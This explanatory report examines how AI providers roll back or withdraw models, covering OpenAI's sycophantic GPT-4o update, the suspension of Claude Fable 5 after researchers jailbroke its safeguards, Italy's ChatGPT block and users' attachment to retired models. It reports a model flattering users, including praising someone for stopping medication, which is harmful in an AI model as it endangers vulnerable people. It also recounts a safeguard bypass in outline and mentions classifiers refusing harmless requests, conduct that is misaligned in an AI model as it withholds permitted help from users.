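Georgetown Law also mentions a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing shortly before the update. More time might have helped, but OpenAI's rule for deciding whether to release the model seems to have mattered more, because the company already had the relevant warning and released the model anyway.

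### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had improved GPT-4o's intelligence and personality, but users immediately complained of absurd flattery. By Saturday, Altman had conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025).

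OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use and feedback, and says the problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night it changed the system prompt, ChatGPT's standing instructions, and on Monday it began the full rollback. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduced a Tuesday post in which Altman said that all free users were back on the earlier version and that paying users would follow. OpenAI had moved everyone back by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

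These dates give rough values for the three times in the exposure formula.

| Part of exposure time | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Release begins, Thursday 24 April | Problem clear, Sunday 27 April | About 3 days |
| Decision | Problem clear, Sunday 27 April | Full rollback begins, Monday 28 April | Up to 1 day |
| Taking effect | Full rollback begins, Monday 28 April | All users moved, late Tuesday 29 April | About 1 day |

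Detecting the problem took about three times as long as carrying out the rollback. The decision may have taken only hours, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the company had decided by Sunday to abandon HH. It may have spent part of Monday preparing the rollback.

OpenAI moved users to the faulty version and back gradually, so not everyone had it for all five days. If each move took exactly one day at a steady pace, and each step happened in the evening, the release and the rollback each add the equivalent of half a day with every user exposed. With the three days between them, the total is roughly four days. An instant rollback on Monday evening would have cut this by half a day. If OpenAI had recognised the problem on Friday evening and followed the same steps from there, it would have cut the total by two days, or half.

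In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after releasing it, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The new version was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags, which mark possible breaches of the rules. This kind of monitoring would be unlikely to detect flattery, such as a compliment about someone's business plan.

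Faults that trigger no alarm or public outcry can last much longer. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened some of GPT-5.2's thinking times and accidentally included the one for users who had asked for extended reasoning. It restored that setting 25 days later, on 4 February.

### The system prompt as a quick patch

OpenAI could change the prompt a day before it began the full rollback because a prompt is only text. Once the company replaces the text on its servers, the new instructions apply the next time someone uses the model.

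*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) uses text that a hacker had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one told it to be warm but honest, and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, said at the time that the original prompt had unintended effects and that the company had found "an antidote", which made it sound as if the prompt was the cause. OpenAI later said that the vibe-matching phrase was not responsible, and that the new prompt was a temporary measure during the rollback.

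Mikhail Parakhin, who had run Bing Chat at Microsoft, doubted that prompting alone could solve the problem. The Decoder quoted him arguing that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is part of its weights and nobody can simply switch it off. OpenAI said the new prompt was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, but gave no measurements of its effect. If the prompt halved the harm from Sunday night onwards, it prevented as much harm as the unpatched model would have done in three-quarters of a day, out of four days in total.

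Later tests suggest that prompts can do more than Parakhin expected, but can also cause new faults. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models, each with an ordinary prompt and with one that told it to put accuracy first. In 390 scenarios designed to reveal sycophancy, the accuracy prompt reduced the failure rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 27.4% to 3.1%, and that of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash from 64.4% to 7.4%. In another 110 scenarios, which tested whether the models would validate users when it was warranted, the accuracy prompt made all eight models worse. Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Gemini's from 5.5% to 41.8%. About half of the failures to validate were severe, whereas nearly all of the remaining sycophantic failures were mild. A provider that patches a prompt overnight therefore needs to check that the model still gives warranted validation, as well as that it has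 become less sycophantic.

### What a version rollback needs

A version rollback replaces the model's weights, so the provider must have kept the old weights and the settings that go with them, such as the filters and the connections to other software. In ordinary software, engineers can often remove one faulty change and keep the rest of an update. OpenAI couldn't do this with GPT-4o because training had blended all the changes into one set of weights. It would have had to train and test the model again to remove only the thumbs-up signal. The rollback therefore also removed the update's intended improvements, which included better problem-solving in science and mathematics, according to the release note quoted by BGR.

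The old version also needs machines to run on. A hypothetical provider that has 1,000 machines and needs 850 of them at the busiest hour can take only 150 out of service at a time to load the old weights. If loading and checking each batch takes three hours, the seven batches take 21 hours. A provider with enough spare machines to run both versions can switch much faster, but it has to pay for machines that are usually idle. OpenAI said only that its rollback took around 24 hours so that it could keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

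Engineers usually carry out both releases and rollbacks in stages. In a staged release, sometimes called a canary release, they send a small share of requests to the new version first, then increase the share as long as error rates and response times stay normal. In a rollback, they make the same checks on the old version, because the software around it may have changed since it last ran. OpenAI finished rolling back GPT-4o for free users before it finished for paying users.

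A staged release limits harm only if the early stage lasts longer than the fault takes to show. OpenAI went from the first users to all of them in about a day, but the problem took about three days to become clear. If OpenAI had stopped at one user in ten until Sunday evening, the total exposure by then would have been equivalent to every user having the new version for at most 0.3 days, rather than 2.5 days. A tenth of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would still have been about 50 million people, probably enough to produce the same complaints. But OpenAI would also have had to take those complaints seriously despite the favourable ratings from its A/B test, which was already an early stage of this kind.

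Both versions must also be able to read users' stored data. Suppose an update saves users' notes in a new format. If the provider restores the old version, that version may be unable to open notes saved since the update. Restoring a backup from before the update would solve that problem but delete those notes. To avoid this, providers usually make the change in two releases. The first can read both formats but still writes the old one, and the second starts writing the new one. If the second release fails, the provider can go back to the first without losing any data.

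Rolling back can also fail for reasons unrelated to data. The old version may have a security hole that the update closed, or other software may now depend on a function that only the new version has. In such cases engineers "roll forward", leaving the new version in place and releasing a repair as soon as they can. For a model, this may mean another round of training, which is not guaranteed to remove the original fault.

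### What the old version could not take back

The rollback didn't change the advice people had already received. When one user wrote that they had stopped their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them, according to CNN (2025). Georgetown Law cites a similar reply to someone who had stopped medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. Another user said that after an hour of conversation, the model began insisting that they were a messenger from God.

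Most of these examples come from users' posts, and some of the users were probably testing the chatbot or joking. The posts show what the model would say but not how many people followed its advice, so nobody can quantify the harm that remained after the rollback. OpenAI could have reduced that harm by warning people who had asked about their health or finances that weekend. In July 2025, Georgetown Law was still asking whether and how the company had told users that they had received such replies.

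Some of the flattery also stayed within ChatGPT. If a user continued one of that weekend's conversations on Wednesday, the restored model's context included the earlier replies, much as the context of Bing's chatbot had included its own hostile replies. ChatGPT can save facts about a user as memories and use them in later conversations, and the update had changed when it did so. If it saved a note that a user was about to launch a brilliant company, the restored version could use that note too. OpenAI said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In its two accounts of the incident, it didn't mention reviewing or deleting memories from those days.

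Researchers and reporters have since linked much more serious harm to GPT-4o, but not specifically to the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine people who were hospitalized and three who died. In early 2026, a California judge decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm among ChatGPT users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. People used several versions of ChatGPT over these months, including the one OpenAI restored in April.

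### The faults of the restored version

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. The company could have gone back further, but it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Those improvements were in the same weights as the flattery, so users who got the improvements also got the flattery.

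OpenAI published no sycophancy scores for HH or GG, so outsiders have only their own impressions by which to judge its claim that the rollback made ChatGPT more balanced. Later tests compare GPT-4o with its successors. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o in the chat interface and contradicted users more, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, also did better in a comparison by Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

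Two tests of a model under the same name can also give very different results. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared its own October 2025 API tests of GPT-5 with another benchmark's mid-August results. GPT-5's behaviour had completely reversed, while GPT-4o's had stayed about the same. A provider that wants to return to a tested version should therefore identify that exact version, since a name like GPT-5 may not be specific enough.

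Other companies' models are sycophantic too. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations. Its baseline, an average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, was more sycophantic than about 65% of the other models. Sycophancy had risen slightly since 2024, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). The results showed no sign of general improvement after the April incident, even though it had made the problem widely known.

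### OpenAI's promises and its later record

In its longer account of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. This rule would have reversed the April decision to launch. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give more weight to staff impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try an early version. It had not announced the April update prominently because it expected the change to be subtle, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations. Its first statement had also promised a choice of personalities and training that gave more weight to long-term satisfaction.

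OpenAI's promises about what users would see are the easiest to check. It now offers a choice of personalities, and its release notes regularly announce changes of tone. It has been less consistent about reporting limitations. The notes for a voice update in June 2025 listed known problems, including odd sounds resembling advertisements, but the notes for five updates to the style or personality of ChatGPT's everyday models between January and May 2026 listed none for the new style. One of these updates, on 16 March, reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which had evidently reached the public again. Such phrases encourage people to keep chatting, which was one of Model Behavior's complaints about HH.

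It is much harder to tell whether staff can now stop a launch because a model feels wrong. A blocked launch might leave no public trace. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them. The commercial pressure behind the April decision also continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, and daily return visits were among the measures that had favoured HH.

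On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for internal records on model sycophancy, child safety and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

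## Withdrawing a whole model, as with Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, and Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. Claude Fable 5, the only one of the two that had been open to the public, returned after 19 days. By contrast, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each decided for themselves how to correct their products, and kept most of the product running while they did so.

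Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model, and gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers that checked each exchange and blocked requests that looked like hacking.

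### From release to suspension

On Thursday night, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning they had got past its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. An official said the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, and was given no further details.

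The formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

Fable 5 had been public for less than four days. At least two of those days passed before Amazon's call. The government then decided in less than a day, and Anthropic carried out the order in under five hours. OpenAI had taken about a day to return everyone to the older GPT-4o because it had to put another version in place without disrupting the service. Anthropic did not have to deploy a replacement because its other models were already running and customers could switch to them.

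### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

Lutnick's letter required a licence to export the models anywhere outside the United States or transfer them to any foreign person inside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Reuters saw a copy of the letter, and its *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

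Officials were worried about a few foreign intelligence services, but they barred every foreign national from using the model, and Anthropic then cut off every user. Anthropic said it had to because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

A provider typically knows a customer's email address, payment details and network address, which shows roughly where the connection comes from. None of these reveals nationality. A French engineer in Boston may share a network address and a company account with the American at the next desk, and an American on holiday in Rome connects from Italy. Axios noted that Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out. Anthropic could probably have extended that block to more countries the same evening, but the order also covered foreigners in the United States.

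| Whom the provider wants to exclude | What it must know | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Which accounts belong to it | That organisation's users |
| Everyone in one country | Where each connection comes from | People there who do not disguise their location |
| Everyone of foreign nationality | Each person's citizenship | Foreign nationals, if the provider has checked everyone |
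| Everyone | Nothing about the users | All users |

Asking users for a passport would not have solved the problem quickly. Suppose a provider has 10 million users in the United States, including 600,000 foreign nationals (these numbers are invented). A document check that catches 99% of the foreign nationals would miss 6,000, and each one could put the company in breach of the order. A company facing criminal penalties will probably prefer to block everyone, at least until it has a check the government accepts.

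A provider can withdraw access from some users and not others only if it can already tell them apart. This may explain why access to Mythos 5 began to return before access to Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. On 26 June, the government approved restoring Mythos 5 to some US organisations. Anthropic had chosen Mythos 5's users individually, so officials could approve a list of names. Fable 5 had no such list, and its users had to wait until the government lifted the whole order.

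In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they need internal controls for users' nationality. A provider with such controls could keep serving Americans under a similar order, but it would have to collect identity documents from all its users in advance, even though such an order might never come.

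Anthropic could also distinguish between kinds of request. The government was worried about hacking, so uses such as planning lessons or translating letters were unrelated to its concern. In principle, Anthropic could have sent every request involving code to an older model for a few weeks and let Fable 5 answer the rest. This feature pause would have been a much more precise response to the jailbreak, but it would not have satisfied an order that covered the whole model.

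### How serious the bypass was

The government's concern was reasonable because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so only the safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to offer openly. If Amazon's researchers could get past those safeguards within days, a foreign intelligence service might do the same and get further. An administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security apparatus, which could happen within weeks. Another said that no other company's model had passed the bar set by Mythos.

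Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company's unwillingness to address the concerns had destroyed trust. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

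Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it said the bypass allowed only requests within this safety margin. It argued that governments would halt nearly all new releases if they recalled models over findings like this, because no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

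Anthropic's account changed somewhat. On 12 June, it mentioned only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It described the exploit code on 30 June, after two weeks of work with the government and Amazon.

The most useful outside opinion comes from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who has advised on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and of technology with both civil and military uses. She read the research report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. The researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software need to ask. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she explained that Fable 5 had at first refused, and that the researchers needed a manual process with several steps to get the result. Her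 judgement is independent, though she relied on Anthropic to give her the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions, though many work for companies that use or sell such models.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had led it to act. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses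 models.

Moussouris's reading and the comparison with weaker models support Anthropic's account of what the bypass had produced, but they are less useful for judging what a more determined attacker might have obtained with a better version of it. Anthropic answered that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. That makes a serious breach less likely but doesn't rule one out, and Anthropic itself expected someone to find such a method eventually. A short voluntary pause on Friday morning might have been a sensible precaution even if the finding later proved minor. Withdrawing the model from everyone for weeks required much stronger evidence because it did much more harm to legitimate users.

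The two sides had no common standard for this judgement. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed standard scores a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's and Moussouris's descriptions, Amazon's method would score low on at least the first and third criteria. A government and a company could still disagree about the scores, but their disagreement would be more specific than one about whether a model is safe.

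### What came back in July

On 30 June, Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own platforms. Customers using it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It said the classifier blocked the specific technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic could make this fix in under three weeks because the classifier is separate from the model. Google's image model had itself produced the wrong pictures, and Google took six months to bring the feature back with a new model.

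The repair made Fable 5 worse at some ordinary work. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Because attacks are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms can affect far more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send a million coding requests a day and 20 of them use the reported technique. A classifier that catches 99% of these misses about one every five days. If it also flags an extra 0.5% of the harmless requests, it sends about 5,000 of those to the weaker model each day, or about 250 for every real attempt it blocks. Most of these users still get an answer, though some will get a worse one.

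Anthropic has not published the actual rate of false alarms. The 99% figure is Anthropic's own and applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a variation. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, on the education company DeepLearning.AI's site, reported complaints within days that coding tasks were more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to improve the classifier over the following weeks.

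### Who can order a withdrawal

The US government used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department regularly notifies companies privately, in "is-informed" letters, that they need a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), it has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. No previous letter had been as broad as this one, which barred all foreigners everywhere from a commercial product. Kessler said such letters do not necessarily go through the review by other departments that a licence application does. This lets the government act within a day, but it also means that fewer people check whether the order is proportionate.

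It is uncertain whether the law covers Fable 5. Export control experts told Reuters that companies generally do not export AI models. Customers use them remotely, and the export regulations do not control remote access. Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order but complied, which left the legal question open.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, since officials track goods through inventories and serial numbers. But a model that runs only on a company's servers also has a chokepoint, and Anthropic shut off access there in an evening. Anthropic had no way to block some users while still serving others.

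The European Union has a more formal power over general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Under *Article 93* of its AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. Article 3 defines the last two terms for AI systems. Withdrawal means stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall means getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system that organisations already have. Anthropic did both at once when it switched off Fable 5, because new and existing customers depended on the same servers. A provider that had published a model's weights could stop offering downloads but could not disable the copies people already had.

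The European Commission can gather evidence before it makes such a request. *Article 92* allows it to evaluate a model through an API or by examining the source code, and to appoint independent experts to do so. It may also begin a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer to reduce the risk. But the dialogue is optional, and Article 93 makes an evaluation a condition only for requiring measures to reduce a systemic risk, not for restriction, withdrawal or recall, even though these can disrupt users much more.

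Article 93 began to apply on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 93*), about seven weeks after the Fable 5 order. It concerns the EU market, so a provider could comply by blocking the model there and leaving it running elsewhere. Italy had already tried this kind of regional restriction.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a massive scale to train its models, and opened an investigation under the EU's privacy law. The authority lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. OpenAI didn't have to establish anyone's nationality, so people in the rest of Europe kept access.

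This gave economists an unusual opportunity to study the sudden loss of a chatbot, because they could compare Italians with people in similar countries that had kept it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the public activity of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Their method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of the block as

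(Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

The second bracket removes changes that affected everyone, such as people working less as Easter approached. The reported fall of about 50% in Italian output in the first two business days covers only new software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day only 2.4% of these users released anything, and the block reduced this by about 1.2 percentage points. The broader measures of their work showed no significant change.

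The same economists replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They followed over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output, although Italians closed fewer of the reported problems in their projects. Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about two percentage points more likely to produce anything on a given day, from an average of 23%, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. The economists suggest that beginners may have lost more time to ChatGPT's mistakes than they saved with its help, or may simply have been distracted by it.

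*Beyond Code* (2025) found the opposite overall, an 8.7% fall in Italian developers' productivity in the first week. So it is unclear whether the block did Italian programmers much harm. They could still use other tools, including GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology. A longer block, or one in 2026, when programmers rely on AI for much more of their work, could have quite different results. After the Fable 5 suspension, business customers complained about losing a model that their security and software teams had started to use.

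There is clearer evidence that people looked for ways around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a person's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the person appears to be where the server is. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose 52.2 points above Kreitmeir and Raschky's estimate of their level without the block. The increase averaged 20.6 points over the week. Google scales these figures to a country's own search activity, so they don't measure the share of Italians who searched for a VPN. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9%, while use of Tor's ordinary entry points hardly changed.

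Searching for a VPN doesn't prove that someone used one to reach ChatGPT, but VPNs were easy to get and Italian websites published instructions. Many employers forbid VPNs on work devices, so the block probably had the most effect on people who followed their employer's rules. The block would have been a weak barrier against the foreign intelligence services that worried the US government in 2026, which have far more experience than Italian programmers at hiding their location.

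## User dependence

Anthropic's customers had used Fable 5 for less than four days when they lost access to it. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI removed it in August 2025, and users protested so strongly that within three days the company promised to bring it back. Both removals worked technically, but OpenAI reversed its decision because the removal hurt people who had built part of their work or private lives around the model.

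User dependence consists of habits, attachment or lost skills that make losing a system hard for its users. It tends to grow the longer people use the system. A shutdown drill won't reveal it, because a drill only measures how quickly the servers respond.

### How dependence builds up

People who use the same model for months learn how it responds. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, describes users who had learned GPT-4o's quirks, worked out elaborate prompts and built their working routines around its answers. Suppose a novelist has found that one model writes better dialogue if she first describes each character's childhood. Its replacement may ignore the childhood, or put it into the dialogue. She can learn how the new model responds, but she has to spend that time again, and the provider decides when. This dependence probably grows fastest in the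 first weeks, when there is most to learn, and more slowly afterwards as she adds prompts.

Attachment grows as people confide in a chatbot. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites a 12-week study by Skjuve and colleagues of 25 users of the companion app Replika. Most of their relationships with the chatbot formed gradually, though people differed widely in how much they disclosed. Jaime Banks, whose research Lai discusses, argues that deep attachment can also form quickly, so a provider can't assume that users won't become attached during a short trial. When a model is withdrawn, attached users lose a history of shared conversations as well as a familiar manner. One user in Lai's study, who had a companion called Rui in ChatGPT, wrote after the model changed, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

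Users can also lose skills. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey about lung procedures, defines deskilling as a decline in clinical abilities that people already had, because automation leaves them less independent practice. The loss should grow the longer users rely on the system, and they may not notice it while the system is helping them. If the provider removes the system, they have to do the work with less skill than they had before they started using it.

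These losses fall on users first, and affect the provider only if users complain or cancel. A provider that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to underestimate what users lose.

### From removal to retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model and, without warning, removed the menu that let users choose GPT-4o, o3 and other models. According to Wu, OpenAI jokingly had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch broadcast, apparently not expecting users to mind.

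ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by then, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some complained of broken workflows, or suspected that the new automatic model selection was sending their questions to cheaper models. Others felt a personal loss, and in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. On Sunday, Altman said that GPT-4o would return. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models they depended on for work had been a mistake.

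OpenAI could correct this mistake within days because it still had the weights and the machines to run them. It restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users and kept GPT-5 as the default. In late September, however, Nick Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. So people who relied on GPT-4o for emotional support couldn't count on having it for those conversations.

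On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. The company said it had responded to complaints from the previous August by giving GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality, better support for creative work, and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Most use had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI did not reverse its decision this time, though developers kept their access through the API for the time being.

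OpenAI didn't say how many people the 0.1% represented, but on a service of ChatGPT's size it could be hundreds of thousands. The share was also higher among the paying users who could choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid (an invented figure) and OpenAI counted everyone, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. Some may have stopped choosing GPT-4o because of the switching Turley had described, or because the app opened with another model selected.

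### Why the April rollback was easier

OpenAI had also replaced ChatGPT's model at short notice in April 2025, when it rolled back the flattering update to GPT-4o. It did not have to reverse that rollback. The update was about five days old, so hardly anyone had had time to learn how it behaved or grow attached to it.

| | April 2025 rollback | August 2025 removal | February 2026 retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
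| What users lost | An update to GPT-4o | GPT-4o and several other models | GPT-4o as an option |
| Time since its release | About 5 days | 451 days | 641 days |
| What they used instead | The version from late March | GPT-5, released that day | Mostly GPT-5.2, already the usual choice |
| Notice | Hardly any | None | 15 days |
| Result | Stood | OpenAI reversed it | Stood |

The April rollback and the August removal of GPT-4o differed in more than how long people had used the model. In April, after users complained about an update, OpenAI restored the version they had used the week before. In August, it removed GPT-4o on its own initiative, moved users to a model that was new to them, and ended their choice among several models. Any of these differences could explain part of the protest, so the comparison can't show how much a year of use contributed to it.

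OpenAI had also updated GPT-4o several times before August, so users who mourned it as a unique personality had become attached to a model that had already changed. This suggests that attachment can survive gradual change, and that providers might meet less resistance if they replaced models in smaller steps.

### Who protested, and why

Lai collected 1,482 public English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked it against ten categories. About 27% of posts expressed attachment, 13% expressed practical dependence, and 6.3% expressed both. About 59% fitted none of the categories.

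The shares are approximate. Each of the ten categories belongs to one of the two themes, so together the themes should cover all 611 coded posts, but the counts add up to only 501 (402 on attachment plus 192 on practical dependence, minus the 93 that Lai counts under both). The shares also measure posts rather than people, and the ten most active of the 381 accounts wrote 28% of the posts.

Lai also examined whether people who wrote about losing a choice protested in particular ways. Of the 31 posts that used strong words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of the 1,410 posts with little or no such language. Talk of grief and betrayal showed no similar pattern. Lai calls the result suggestive because the first group had only 31 posts. If it holds, giving people notice and a choice would probably reduce their anger at OpenAI's conduct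 more than their grief.

Wu collected a much larger sample over a longer period, with 61,846 original posts using the same hashtag from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts according to Wu's own definitions, allowing up to two reasons per post. The model identified an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, or for opposing changes to it, in 22,879 posts.

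| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of the answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a history of working together | 11.4% |

Emotional reasons were the most common in both studies, but neither study suggests that the movement consisted only of people in love with a chatbot. In Wu's sample, many people objected mainly to how OpenAI had made the decision. Emotional and practical reasons also overlapped. Of the posts that mentioned personalised help or a shared working history, 63% also mentioned trust or a relationship. A writer who has worked on a novel with a model every evening for a year may find the two hard to separate.

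The exact percentages depend on how reliably GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, and Wu has published only interim checks of its reliability. On a sample of 200 posts, one human researcher and a majority of five language models agreed moderately to well on the main reasons, with Cohen's kappa between 0.52 and 0.80. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Wu had not yet completed similar checks for the users' demands or the general themes.

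Attachment may also vary by country, or at least by language. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 150 Japanese and English posts from the first 48 hours after the removal, over 90% of them from X. Attachment appeared in 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78%) but only 29 of the 76 English ones (38%). Naito argues that Japanese culture gives relationships a larger place in people's sense of themselves, but the study didn't test this explanation, and different kinds of people may post about AI on X in each language.

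Naito sorted the posts with help from GPT-5 and reports a kappa of 0.82 between the two. Since they disagreed on 27 of the 150 posts, 0.82 must be their raw agreement, and kappa would be lower, perhaps about 0.7. The gap between the languages is so wide that this error hardly affects the main result. A provider that judges attachment from English-language complaints could badly underestimate it in other languages.

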